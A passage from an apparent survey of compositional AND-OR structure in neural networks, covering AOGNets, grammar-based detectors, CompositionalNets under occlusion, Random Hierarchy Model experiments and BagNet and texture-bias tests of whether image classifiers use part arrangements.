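The network computes each shared node once. Every node applies a small stack of convolutions to its input, and sideways connections link nodes of the same kind and length. With four groups, the full graph has ten nodes of each kind. The published networks use two or four groups per block and stack several blocks.

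The words of this sentence are channels, so the grammar has no rules about wheels, windows or positions in the image. Its AND-node also doesn't require both children to be active. Suppose group 1 has the value 0 and group 2 has the value 2. The node AND 1·2 receives the pair (0, 2), adds a learned correction and passes on the result. If the correction is small, the output is still close to (0, 2), whereas a node that required both groups would output nothing. Training could produce a correction that cancels the 2 whenever group 1 is 0, but the design doesn't encourage this.

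The OR-node adds its children's values instead of choosing one child. Li and colleagues describe the addition as a way to "integrate out" the different decompositions, an idea from probability. The probability that a wheel is either spoked or plain is the sum of the two probabilities, because a wheel can't be both. But activations aren't probabilities, and the children of OR 123 aren't mutually exclusive. They are three calculations on the same channels, and all three contribute to the result on every image.

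As a wiring plan, the grammar worked well. Li and colleagues compared their networks with the leading designs of the time on ImageNet:

| Network | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 million | 23.0% |
| ResNeXt-101, largest version | 83.9 million | 20.4% |
| DPN-98 | 61.6 million | 20.15% |
| AOGNet-12M | 11.9 million | 22.28% |
| AOGNet-40M | 40.3 million | 19.82% |

The AOGNets perform the same operation at each node as ResNet, so Li and colleagues attribute the improvement over ResNet to the structure of the block. Some of the improvement may come from combining addition with concatenation. DPN-98 also combines them, without a grammar, and comes within 0.33 percentage points of AOGNet-40M. AOGNet-40M's clearest advantage over DPN-98 is that it has about a third fewer parameters.

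A second experiment suggests that the gains don't come from the number of alternatives. Many splits are mirror images, such as 1·23 and 12·3, and Li and colleagues removed one of each pair. With four groups, this leaves five of the ten AND-nodes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the error fell from 19.20% to 18.64% at the same model size, and to 17.99% with the sideways connections. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra channels that the smaller graph left room for.

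Li and colleagues measured interpretability with network dissection, which compares the regions where a channel is active with regions that people have labelled as, for instance, a wheel or a door. The score is the number of different concepts that at least one channel in the last convolutional layer matches. AOGNet had the highest score of the networks compared. But the score only measures single channels, so a network could get a high score with any wiring. Testing whether the AND-nodes act as ANDs would require silencing one child of a node and checking whether the node's output collapses. Li and colleagues report no such test.

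### Parsing the inside of a detection box

An object detector must locate objects and name them. Many detectors work in two stages. One part of the network proposes boxes, and another divides each box into a fixed grid of cells, pools the activations in each cell and classifies the result. In *Towards Interpretable R-CNN by Unfolding Latent Structures*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2017) replaced the fixed grid with a parse.

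The grammar divides a grid of cells into rectangles. It can keep a rectangle whole, as a terminal node, or cut it in two with a vertical or horizontal line. Each cut is an AND-node over the two pieces, and an OR-node selects one of the possible cuts or no cut. A 3 by 3 grid contains 36 rectangles, and a 7 by 7 grid contains 784. The graph covers every layout that such cuts can produce, without anyone labeling parts. The parse for a cat might separate the head from the body if that helps to detect cats.

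In this version, AND-nodes add the scores of their pieces and OR-nodes take the maximum. The program divides the total by the number of pieces only at the end, after it has chosen how to split the object. Suppose a rectangle scores 1.0 whole and each of its halves scores 0.6. The halves win, 1.2 to 1.0, even though they score only 0.6 after the division. When scores are positive, the rule tends to favor splitting, whether or not the pieces fit the object better.

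Training also needs a detour. The scores are random at first, so an OR-node would choose arbitrarily, and the rectangles it passed over would never improve. Wu and colleagues therefore begin with OR-nodes that average their children, and switch to the maximum later. They note that during the first stage the AND-OR graph "is actually an AND Graph". This gives a useful comparison, because they also tested networks that never made the switch. The table gives average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007, a score that rewards finding the objects and penalises false alarms:

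| Grid | OR-nodes average throughout | OR-nodes choose after the first pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| 5 × 5 | 81.5 | 82.1 |
| 7 × 7 | 81.7 | 82.0 |

The same detector without a graph scored 82.0. Networks that switched only after seven passes scored about 80.7. Choosing a layout and having a graph therefore each made almost no difference to how well the detector worked. The results were similar on a stricter test of the boxes, with 67.8 for averaging, 68.6 for choosing and 67.9 without a graph (for the 7-by-7 grid).

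Wu and Song changed the operations in a later version, built on the detector Faster R-CNN. A small sub-network gives every rectangle a value between 0 and 1. AND-nodes average the values of their pieces, which removes the bias towards cutting rectangles up, and OR-nodes take the largest value. The program then keeps the activations of the rectangles in the winning parse and sets the rest to zero before classifying the box. The OR-nodes in this design choose a layout, and their choice affects the classification because the classifier receives nothing from the other layouts. Zhang and colleagues' part graphs had no such influence on the network they described.

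A strong piece can still make up for a weak one at an AND-node, as in the parse of the toy car, since scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two scores of 0.5. A rectangle is also not necessarily a part. In the late layers of a deep network, the activations at one position depend on a wide area of the image, so the piece in the lower left corner of the box may carry information about the whole animal.

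Accuracy again stayed about the same. The best version with a 5-by-5 grid matched Faster R-CNN on PASCAL, at 82.1, and came just below it on the larger COCO dataset, at 38.2 against 38.5. Wu and Song also tried keeping only the most valuable rectangles, which gave 80.4 on PASCAL, and removing only those, which gave 81.4. The two tests are hard to compare because the suggested cut-off (the number of cells in the grid) would keep 25 of the 225 rectangles in the first and 200 in the second. The higher score after removal therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the values fail to pick out the important parts.

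The evidence that the parses are meaningful is pictures of sensible-looking layouts. Wu and Song acknowledge that the learned graph isn't easy to interpret and that they have no good way to measure interpretability. They propose two criteria for future work: an object should keep its layout when the photograph changes slightly, and objects of one category should share a small number of layouts. These would be good tests of the OR-nodes, since a node that selects a new layout for every photograph is only fitting noise.

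### Parts, poses and occluders

Kortylewski and colleagues tie their nodes much more closely to parts. A CompositionalNet keeps the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, such as VGG-16 or ResNeXt, and replaces the classification layers. At each position of the last feature map, the activations of all channels form a vector, which the network scales to length 1. Clustering these vectors over the training images gives a dictionary of typical vectors, the cluster centres. Vectors close to the same centre tend to come from similar image patches, such as the tops of bicycle wheels, so the centres serve as part detectors.

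For each class, the network has four templates. A template lists how often each part should occur at each position, and its score at position i, leaving out constants, is

Eᵢ = log Σₖ αᵢₖ · exp(30 · μₖ·fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the vector at that position, μₖ is the centre of cluster k, and αᵢₖ is the expected share of part k there. This sum is itself a kind of OR. If a template expects a spoked wheel half of the time and a plain one otherwise, either will do. Although the formula adds, it comes close to choosing. A centre with a similarity of 0.9 to the vector contributes exp(6), or about 400, times as much as one with a similarity of 0.7, so the best match usually decides the score.

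The network also has five models of what clutter looks like, learned from photographs without any of the objects. Let Oᵢ be the score of the best of these at position i. Then

S(template) = Σ max(Eᵢ, Oᵢ) and S(class) = max S(template).

In other words, the network explains each position either as part of the object or as something in front of it, whichever fits better. Suppose a bush covers the door of a car, and every clutter score is −4:

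| Class | Wheel position | Window position | Door position | Total without clutter models | Total with clutter models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | −1 | −1 | −9 | −11 | −6 |
| bus | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −10 |

Without the clutter models, covering one door is enough to make the graph classify the car as a bus. With them, no position can subtract more than 4 from a class's score, and the car class scores highest. However, the AND-node no longer requires any particular part. If the bush covered all three positions, every class would score −12.

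Kortylewski and colleagues call this a simple two-layered AND-OR graph. Each template combines parts for one pose of the object, and the model uses the best template for the class. They say that more layers are possible, but that two were enough for their purpose of recognising partly hidden objects.

### The occlusion experiments

The main experiment trained networks on photographs of unobstructed vehicles and tested them on photographs with 20% to 80% of the vehicle covered. In one version, the researchers pasted other objects over the vehicles. In another, they took photographs from COCO in which something really stood in front. They also tried a harder task with 100 ImageNet classes. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNeXt, then that of a CompositionalNet built on it, in per cent:

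| Test | 0% covered | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, pasted objects | 99.7 / 99.7 | 94.5 / 98.0 | 76.7 / 93.0 | 55.9 / 83.3 |
| Vehicles, real obstructions | 99.5 / 99.0 | 92.9 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 93.5 | 73.9 / 91.8 |
| The same, after training with pasted obstructions | 99.6 / 99.0 | 94.5 / 95.0 | 93.1 / 94.1 | 89.0 / 91.8 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 97.1 / 94.2 | 53.0 / 56.1 | 25.5 / 32.6 | 10.5 / 16.0 |

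In the last row, the ordinary network had trained on images with random patches blanked out, and the CompositionalNet had not.

The first two rows are strong evidence for building in parts. The two networks share their convolutional layers and are equally good on clear photographs, but the one with built-in parts has a growing advantage as more of the vehicle is covered. The third row weakens this evidence considerably, because training the ordinary network on vehicles with things pasted over them removes most of its disadvantage. Only 73 of the real photographs were in the most heavily covered group, so the remaining gap there, 89.0% against 91.8%, amounts to two photographs. Built-in structure replaced training images of partly covered vehicles, which is valuable if such images are scarce, but it did not do anything that training can't.

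The method was far from solving the problem in general, as the last row shows. With 100 classes and most of the object covered, both networks failed on the great majority of images. The CompositionalNet also did worse than the other network when nothing covered the object. Kortylewski and colleagues had developed it mainly on vehicles, which are rigid, and expected animals to need a better model of moving limbs.

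These results are from 2020 and come from networks that learned their features from ImageNet. We can't infer from them how large a gap remains for the much bigger vision models trained since. The third row gives some reason to expect a smaller gap, because a large collection of everyday photographs contains many partly hidden objects.

### Whether the graph or the training objective does the work

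The same paper has the best evidence in this line of research on whether nodes keep the roles their designers gave them. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training objective has two extra terms. One keeps the cluster centres close to vectors that really occur in the training images. The other keeps each template close to the parts that the images really contain. Kortylewski and colleagues removed both terms, left the graph exactly as it was, and trained again:

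| Network | 0% covered | 60–80% covered by pasted objects | Mean over all 13 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNeXt | 99.7% | 55.9% | 83.4% |
| CompositionalNet, clustering only | 98.1% | 67.9% | 87.0% |
| CompositionalNet, trained without the extra terms | 99.5% | 58.3% | 84.4% |
| CompositionalNet, trained with both terms | 99.7% | 83.3% | 94.1% |

The network with the AND-OR graph was hardly more robust than the one without it when both were trained only to classify. It also did worse than it had before this training, when its parts and templates came straight from clustering. A likely reason is that comparing Eᵢ with Oᵢ makes sense only while both measure how well something explains the image. When training can move the centres and templates to wherever they best separate cars from buses, the network still computes max(Eᵢ, Oᵢ), but a low Eᵢ no longer means that something is in the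 way.

This result supports the suspicion that training for accuracy alone doesn't lead a network to learn parts, but it also means that building a place for parts into the architecture isn't enough. AOGNets and the parsing detectors have no comparable terms in their objectives, so there is little reason to assume that their nodes took on the intended roles.

The templates seem to have become recognisable alternatives. For cars, bicycles and buses, each of the four templates covers mostly one range of viewing directions, although the network received no information about direction. For aeroplanes, which also tilt and climb, the templates are more mixed. Before training with labels began, the researchers had sorted the training images into four groups by the arrangement of their parts, so the division into poses was already partly there.

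The arrangement of parts matters too, and this sometimes lowers the network's accuracy. As a detector, a CompositionalNet built on VGG-16 scored 91.7 on unobstructed vehicles when it located their centres itself, but 74.2 when it used boxes from a standard proposal network. Kortylewski and colleagues explain that these boxes are often slightly off centre, so the parts don't line up with the templates. An ordinary detector using such proposals scored 98.0 on the same test. The templates thus behave like AND-nodes with real and rather rigid horizontal links.

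Networks built on VGG-16 marked the covered region most accurately, but the one built on the last layers of ResNeXt classified covered vehicles best. This complicates the view that robustness comes from recognising what is in the way. The researchers conjecture that ordinary training on ImageNet had already made ResNeXt's features less sensitive to obstructions. Covered and uncovered positions would then be harder for the clutter models to distinguish, while the class would stay easier to recognise. If so, part of the robustness of the best CompositionalNet came from layers that were not designed as a graph.

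### A generator with few active units

A generator network turns a list of random numbers into a picture, layer by layer. In *Inducing Hierarchical Compositional Model by Sparsifying Generator Network*, Xing, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue that such networks already have the levels of an image grammar, from scene to object to part to edge, but that these levels are hard to see because too many units help draw each thing. To make the levels visible, they keep the values of only the k most active units in a layer and set the others to zero.

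In the first layer after the random numbers, the picture is a 4 by 4 grid of positions with 3,200 channels each, and only the 8 strongest channels at each position survive. This resembles an OR-node, except that it picks 8 patterns out of 3,200, while an OR-node in a parse graph picks one. In later layers, each channel instead keeps its strongest quarter of positions, for example 16 out of 64, regardless of the other channels. One position can therefore have hundreds of active channels and another none. With 512 channels, an average of up to 128 are active per position. Xing and colleagues also describe these layers as OR-nodes that select among candidate patterns at a position, but their rule selects positions for each pattern.

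The AND-nodes are easier to accept in a generator because an active unit adds its pattern to a small neighbourhood of the next layer. It contributes all its pieces at once, so no separate rule has to require them all. The next round of selection may still delete some of the pieces.

The sparse generator produced good images for its time. Its Fréchet inception distance on faces was 16.62, compared with 18.85 for the best of seven other methods. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Xing and colleagues evaluated the parts by taking the small image that each unit of the part layer produces by itself and searching the training photographs for a match. The average match for faces was 0.83 with the sparsity rule and 0.33 without it. For cars, it was 0.76 with the rule and 0.31 without it. The units at the position of an eye produced various eyes,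 and never a nose or a mouth.

The rule makes single units draw recognisable things, as one might expect when a few units have to produce what many did before. The variety of eyes is also the closest thing here to a learned OR-node. But the photographs were cropped around the face, so the eyes are in nearly the same place every time, and a unit active in that place could hardly draw anything but eyes. A direct test would switch off one eye pattern, switch on another, and check whether the rest of the face still fits. Xing and colleagues show the tree of patterns but don't report such a swap.

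The rule of keeping only the k strongest activations has lasted better than the grammar it was part of. Researchers used it in the k-sparse autoencoders they applied to InceptionV1 in 2025. They fit these autoencoders to a finished network, so the network's accuracy doesn't change, but there is no guarantee that the network computes with the parts the autoencoders find.

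## Whether training on hierarchical data produces a hierarchy inside the network

Nobody knows the true parse of a photograph, so researchers can't check the parts a network learns against it. A group of physicists around Matthieu Wyart therefore uses synthetic data. They draw up a random grammar, generate examples from it, train a network on them and look inside the network for the grammar's symbols. In most of these experiments the network is an ordinary one, without AND-nodes or OR-nodes, and is trained only on the examples and their labels.

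### A grammar with random rules

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the Random Hierarchy Model. The model starts from a class label and rewrites it L times. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol can turn into any of m groups of s symbols from the level below. A group is an AND, because all its members must occur, in order. The m groups for one symbol, which the paper calls synonyms, are an OR. The paper describes the model as a context-free grammar, which translates exactly into an AND-OR graph.

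Take 8 classes, 8 symbols per level, groups of two (s = 2), four synonyms (m = 4) and three levels (L = 3). One input might arise like this:

```
class 5 → A D
A → a b      D → c a
a → 2 3      b → 7 1      c → 4 8      a → 5 5

input: 2 3 7 1 4 8 5 5
```

The symbol a occurs twice, once as 23 and once as 55. The researchers draw the rules at random once and use them for all the data. No group belongs to two symbols, so every input has exactly one parse. Every tree has the same shape.

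An input has 2³ = 8 symbols. Generating it takes seven choices among four synonyms (one for the class, two at the next level and four at the last), so each class has 4⁷ = 16,384 members and the whole set has 131,072. The grammar defines them all with only 96 rules, and it permits one in 128 of the possible eight-symbol strings.

### How many examples a deep network needs

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on random samples from such grammars. The error on new inputs stayed high until the training set reached a certain size, and then fell steeply. They recorded the size at which the error dropped below a tenth of the error from guessing, and found that it followed

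P* ≈ n_c · m^L,

where n_c is the number of classes. The number of symbols per level makes no difference. For the grammar above, the formula gives 8 × 4³ = 512 examples, or 0.4% of the data. (It holds for large m, so with four synonyms it gives only the order of magnitude.) A fourth level would raise the prediction to 2,048, while the whole set would grow to about 8.6 billion.

Shallow networks do far worse. Even on grammars with two levels, networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the size of the whole set to reduce the error to 70% of the error from guessing. So did deep networks under "lazy" training, in which the inner weights hardly move from their random starting values and the network learns no new features. The lazy networks failed even when their layers matched the tree of the grammar. This comparison, which was missing for the part graphs fitted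 to VGG-16, shows that the right architecture isn't enough and that success depends on what the inner layers learn.

### Grouping synonyms by counting

Suppose the symbol a comes first in 25% of the inputs of class 5. The grammar picks one of the four synonymous groups that stand for a regardless of the class, so each group comes first in 6.25% of those inputs. In another class the percentages differ, but the four synonyms are still equally common. Groups that stand for a different symbol almost always have different frequencies across the classes. Counting how often each group occurs with each label is therefore enough to find the synonyms. Replacing each group with its symbol shortens the input from eight symbols to four, and repeating the procedure eventually gives the class.

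The counts have to be accurate enough for the profiles to stand out. In the example, the three choices that lead to a pair at a given place can be made in 4³ = 64 ways. There are 32 possible pairs, so within a class each pair comes up in two of the 64 ways on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about √2, or 71% of the average, and this variation is the signal. A training set of P examples contains a given pair, at a given place and in a given class, about P/256 times. For P = 512 this count is also about two, and its sampling error is about √2, as large as the signal. The signal emerges from the noise as P grows beyond this. In general, the signal and the sampling error are equal when P = n_c · m^L, which is also the training set size at which deep networks learn the task.

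Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated its first step for a simplified network that has one hidden layer and receives only the first pair of the input. The change in a unit's response to a pair depends only on how often the pair occurs with each label, so with enough examples all synonyms get nearly the same response. This calculation covers only one step and the lowest level of the hierarchy. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) extends the theory to the whole hierarchy by proving that a network trained one layer at a time can learn it efficiently. Ordinary training adjusts all layers at once, and the mechanism remains a well-supported conjecture for that case.

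In another experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues removed these correlations by choosing rules that made each group equally common in every class, at every level. The data were as hierarchical as before, and a short AND-OR graph still described them. Yet deep convolutional networks whose layers matched the tree did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when there were more than two symbols per level. For the smallest grammar of this kind, the task is to decide whether a count is odd or even, the same task that had no short formula of AND interactions. A hierarchy in the data is therefore not enough to produce one in the network. The small parts must also be correlated with the label on their own.

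### Exchanging synonyms

If a network has grouped the synonyms, exchanging them should leave its inner layers unchanged. Cagnetta and colleagues measure this with

S(k, l) = ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(P_l x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²⟩,

where f_k(x) is the list of activations in layer k for the input x, and P_l replaces every group of level-l symbols with a randomly chosen synonym (level 1 is the input). The brackets denote averages. The numerator is the change that the exchange causes, and the denominator is the difference between two unrelated inputs. A value of 1 means that the exchange alters the layer as much as a completely new input would, and 0 means that the layer treats the synonyms as identical.

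They tracked this measure in a four-layer network on a grammar with three levels and eight each of classes, symbols and synonyms. The predicted training set size, n_c · m^L, is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, out of nearly 17 million inputs. As the training set grew towards this size, the sensitivity fell together with the test error. Layers from the second onwards stopped responding to exchanges of input pairs, and layers from the third onwards stopped responding to exchanges one level up. In general, level-l synonyms merged at layer l + 1. Synonyms at all levels merged at about the same training set size. For grammars with different numbers of levels and synonyms, the curves for the lowest level coincided once the researchers divided the training set size by the predicted size.

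Synonyms start to merge at the second layer because a weighted sum can't merge them on its own. With eight symbols and four synonyms each, a first-layer unit would have to satisfy 24 equations with only 16 weights to give all synonyms of each symbol the same total. The same limit prevented a single unit from accepting wheel with window and headlamp with grille while rejecting the mixed pairs.

This directly tests whether a network treats alternatives as interchangeable, and these networks do. To succeed on this grammar, a network must also respect the ANDs. With eight synonyms per symbol, every pair of input symbols is a valid group, and the first symbol alone gives little information about what the pair stands for, so a network with almost no errors must be combining both.

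The evidence for a learned hierarchy is less complete. The researchers sized the convolutional layers to fit the tree, so that each first-layer unit received exactly one pair and each second-layer unit exactly two. This built in the division of the input into parts, so the network only had to learn which groups mean the same. Deep fully connected networks provide some further support, because they have no such division but learned the task from similar numbers of examples. The measure also covers a whole layer at once, so it doesn't show whether each symbol has its own unit or is spread over many.

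### Parts that can shift

In these grammars every part has a fixed place, whereas the parts of a photographed object can shift a little without changing what the object is. Among common networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, those whose output changes least when an image is slightly and smoothly deformed also tend to make the fewest errors. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) offers an explanation based on a sparse version of the Random Hierarchy Model.

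They add a blank symbol, 0. Each symbol in a group occupies one position in its own block, and s₀ blanks fill the rest. With one blank per symbol, the pair 23 can appear as 2030, 2003, 0230 or 0203. At the next level down, each blank becomes a patch of blanks. The eight-symbol input of the earlier example then has 64 positions, 56 of them empty. Its symbols can move within limits without changing the class, but they stay in the same order.

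Networks became insensitive to these shifts at the same training set size at which they became insensitive to synonyms and learned the task. For convolutional networks, this size was

P* ≈ C · (s₀ + 1)² · n_c · m^L,

with C a constant. One blank per symbol therefore multiplies the number of examples by four, however many levels there are. In networks that learn separate weights for each position, the corresponding factor is (s₀ + 1)^L, which doubles with every additional level. Convolutional networks save examples because what they learn about a part in one place applies everywhere.

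On this account, a network becomes insensitive to small deformations by learning the parts and which displacements don't matter. That would explain the pattern on CIFAR-10, but the evidence there is only a correlation. A network can also become less sensitive to shifts through pooling, without forming any larger parts.

### Sentences whose shape varies

A fixed tree spares the network most of the work of parsing, because it never has to find out where a part begins or ends. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, removed this help by letting each symbol turn into either two or three others. The string abc may then be a group of three, or the pair ab followed by the beginning of something else. The network has to name the symbol at the root of the tree. The predicted number of examples is now

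P* ≈ (p₂²/2)^(1−L) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L−1),

where p₂ is the share of two-way branchings, m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol synonyms, and v is also the number of classes. If both branchings are equally common, the first factor is 8^(L−1), or 64 for three levels. That is the price of not knowing the shape.

The derivation again rests on correlations, here between the root and neighbouring pairs and triples anywhere in the sentence. Convolutional networks, transformers and a network with separate built-in filters for pairs and triples all followed the predicted scaling. With three levels, the network with built-in filters needed far fewer examples than the transformer. As in the experiments on hidden vehicles, built-in structure reduced the number of examples needed but was not essential. Agreement with a scaling law is only indirect evidence of what happens inside a network,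 since another mechanism might need the same number of examples.

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, therefore examined the inside of six- and twelve-layer transformers. These models learned to predict the last token of sentences generated by a grammar with three levels and 1,872 possible tree shapes, without any information about the trees. The test sentences all had the shape with only three-way branchings, which accounts for about one in 8,000 training sentences. Parley looked for the hidden symbols with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a symbol from weighted sums of one layer's activations.

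The loss (the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct token) fell in steps. Guessing at random among the eight tokens would give 2.08. The transformers first settled near 1.21, the loss of a predictor that uses the two preceding tokens but has no information about whether the sentence ends in a pair or a triple. They then reached about 0.69, the loss of a predictor that also uses the fact that the sentence ends in a triple. One way to determine this is to check whether the three tokens before the last group also form a triple, and by this stage a probe could read the symbol for those three tokens. The loss fell again when the probe could read the symbol for the three tokens before those, and a final time when it could read a more abstract symbol that covers the first nine tokens.

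A probe could decode this abstract symbol from about the middle layer onwards, and the remaining layers gradually improved the prediction of the token. Parley compares this to the inside-outside algorithm, a standard method for grammars of this kind. The algorithm builds larger and larger phrases from the tokens, some of them false, and then works back down, using context to discard the false ones.

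Decoding information from a network's activations with a probe can be weak evidence that the network uses it, as the part graphs on VGG-16 showed. The case here is stronger because Parley also calculated the best loss that a predictor can reach if it knows the rules only up to a certain level. A network that does better must be using the higher-level rules somehow. It might still do so through activations other than those the probe reads, and only intervening on the activations the probe reads could settle whether the network uses them.

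Others have found similar symbols using grammars of a different design. According to *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li trained twelve-layer transformers on synthetic grammars and observed bottom-up parsing. Attention heads, the components that move information between positions, attended to phrase boundaries and gathered the information needed to form the parent symbol. Linear probes on the final layers recovered the parse symbols.

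Hierarchical data don't fully determine how a network organises its computation. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* that a grammar with a fixed tree allows two exact ways of predicting the next token. One goes up the tree and back down, level by level, in 2L − 1 steps. The other also goes up level by level but replaces the descent with a single calculation, taking L + 1 steps. They trained transformers on sentences from two artificial languages, and the activations matched one method or the other depending on the number of training sentences and how often a sentence mixed the languages. Both methods form the grammar's hidden symbols on the way up. With too few training sentences, however, transformers recover only the lower levels, so even a network trained on perfectly hierarchical data may contain only part of the hierarchy.

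### Signs of a hidden tree in photographs and text

We could learn little about ordinary networks from these experiments if photographs and text had no such hierarchy. Cagnetta and colleagues made a rough check with CIFAR-10. They assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, which under their law gives between about 1,000 and 30,000 training examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in CIFAR-10, and a range this wide could easily include the actual number even if the law were wrong.

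Diffusion models provide a better test. They learn to remove noise from data, so one can add noise to a photograph, let the model remove it and compare the result with the original. In a grammar, a symbol can be recovered if enough of the symbols below it survive. Up to a critical amount of noise, errors therefore shrink on the way up the tree and the class is preserved. Beyond that amount, errors grow and the class changes abruptly. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reports that experiments confirmed this transition in images and text. Gaussian random fields, which have correlations over distance but no hierarchy, don't reproduce it. The prediction could easily have failed, so its confirmation is real evidence of a hierarchy in natural data, although it doesn't identify the parts or show that a classifier uses them.

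Language models also provide some evidence. The two artificial languages of Doshi and colleagues share the upper rules of their grammar but differ in the lower ones, much as a sentence and its translation share a meaning but not their words. In transformers trained on both languages, the activations for a sentence and its translation were most similar in the middle layers, where the theory places the shared symbols. In OLMo-3-7B, a language model trained on real text, the similarity between English and Polish also peaks in the middle layers. The theory also predicted that the similarity would increase after subtracting from each layer whatever is linearly predictable from the layer before, and it did in pretrained models. These results fit the idea that such models convert words into abstract content and then back into words. They don't establish that the abstract content is a parse, because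 the similarity could come from shared topics rather than shared structure.

Natural grammars differ from the synthetic ones in several ways. Parley and colleagues allowed varying shapes and ambiguity, but they name uniform depth as a limitation. Every token in their grammars lies the same number of levels below the root, whereas a real sentence can nest clauses within clauses. The synthetic rules are also random, which makes it nearly certain that small parts correlate with the label, and learning depends on this correlation.

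Photographs surely have such correlations, since wheels usually mean vehicles, but the correlations may be too strong to make a network learn a hierarchy. In the Random Hierarchy Model, changing one input symbol can change the class, so a network that only added up separate clues from each pair would make many mistakes. To classify well, it has to learn what the pairs stand for and how they combine. A car with one wheel covered is still a car, so classifying photographs may not require this.

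## Whether image networks respond to arrangements of parts

If a network can classify photographs by adding up separate clues, training will do little to make it learn how the parts of an object fit together. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether trained image classifiers rely on separate clues in this way. The car circuit in InceptionV1, whose weights favour windows above wheels, is evidence that a single unit can respond to an arrangement of parts. But the network's decision also depends on many other units, which may respond to a patch of fur or a bit of tyre wherever it appears.

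### What each account predicts

Suppose that, as in the toy car, a wheel contributes 2.0 to the score and a window 1.1, and ignore the small cost of the link. A classifier that adds up local evidence gives the car 3.1 wherever the two parts are. A strict AND also gives 3.1 when both parts are present and properly arranged, but it gives nothing otherwise. Changing the photograph separates the two:

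| Change to the photograph | Sum of local evidence | Strict AND |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| The window moves below the wheel | 3.1 | 0 |
| A sign hides the window | 2.0 | 0 |
| A sign hides both parts | 0 | 0 |
| A second wheel takes the window's place | 4.0 | 0 |

The AND-node in the worked parse lies between these extremes, since it adds up the scores of its parts but subtracts for a misplaced window. Moving parts is therefore the best test of whether a network uses their arrangement at all, while hiding parts tests how strictly it requires them together. If the network simply sums its parts, hiding both the wheel and the window lowers the score by the two separate losses combined, but under a strict AND, hiding both lowers it no more than hiding one.

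The predictions also depend on how large a region counts as local. A square 33 pixels wide can contain an eye and the start of a snout in the right positions, so a classifier that only counts such squares still responds to small arrangements of parts. The two accounts make different predictions about larger arrangements.

### Classifying ImageNet from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can't use large arrangements of parts. These networks, called BagNets, are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1-by-1 convolutions, which take input from only one position, replace most of the 3-by-3 ones. Each unit in the last convolutional layer therefore receives input from a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The images are 224 pixels wide, so even the largest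 square covers only about 2% of the area. The network computes evidence for every class from each square separately, then averages the evidence over all squares, which discards their positions.

With 17-pixel squares, the network's top five guesses included the correct class for 80.5% of ImageNet images, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33-pixel squares, the figure was 87.6%. The most informative squares for the tench, a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because people often pose for photos holding the fish.

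BagNets show that local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet, but ordinary networks may still use arrangements. Brendel and Bethge looked for signs that these networks also rely on local evidence by scrambling images with a texture-synthesis program that preserves local features but not the overall shape. VGG-16 correctly classified 79.4% of the scrambled images, compared with 90.1% of the originals, although people found many of the scrambled images hard to recognise.

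They also tested whether the losses from masking different parts of an image add up. They divided each image into squares and replaced about a quarter of them with their average colour, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the loss from masking these squares together equals the sum of the separate losses, provided the squares are far enough apart. In VGG-16, the two were close for squares more than 30 pixels apart. They differed more in deeper networks, so the evidence in different squares interacted more there.

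A third test masked the parts of each image that most affected a BagNet's output. Covering 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, at most about an eighth of the image, reduced the average probability of VGG-16's leading class to between 0.15 and 0.19. For DenseNet-169, a much deeper network, the average stayed between 0.33 and 0.36. Brendel and Bethge conclude that many networks, VGG-16 most of all, follow a strategy similar to the BagNet's "at least in part". These results make it more likely that the part graphs Zhang and colleagues fitted to VGG-16 describe a sum of weak clues rather than an assembly of parts.

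### Texture against shape

A second kind of experiment tested whether networks classify objects by shape or by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to create images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these from objects and textures that all four networks recognised, then had people and the networks choose among 16 categories. When the choice matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. GoogLeNet is InceptionV1, so a network can contain the car circuit and still mostly follow texture when shape and texture conflict.

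Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer gave away the class. They trained and tested networks on either the ordinary or the repainted images. The figures are again for the top five guesses:

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Repainted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
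| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

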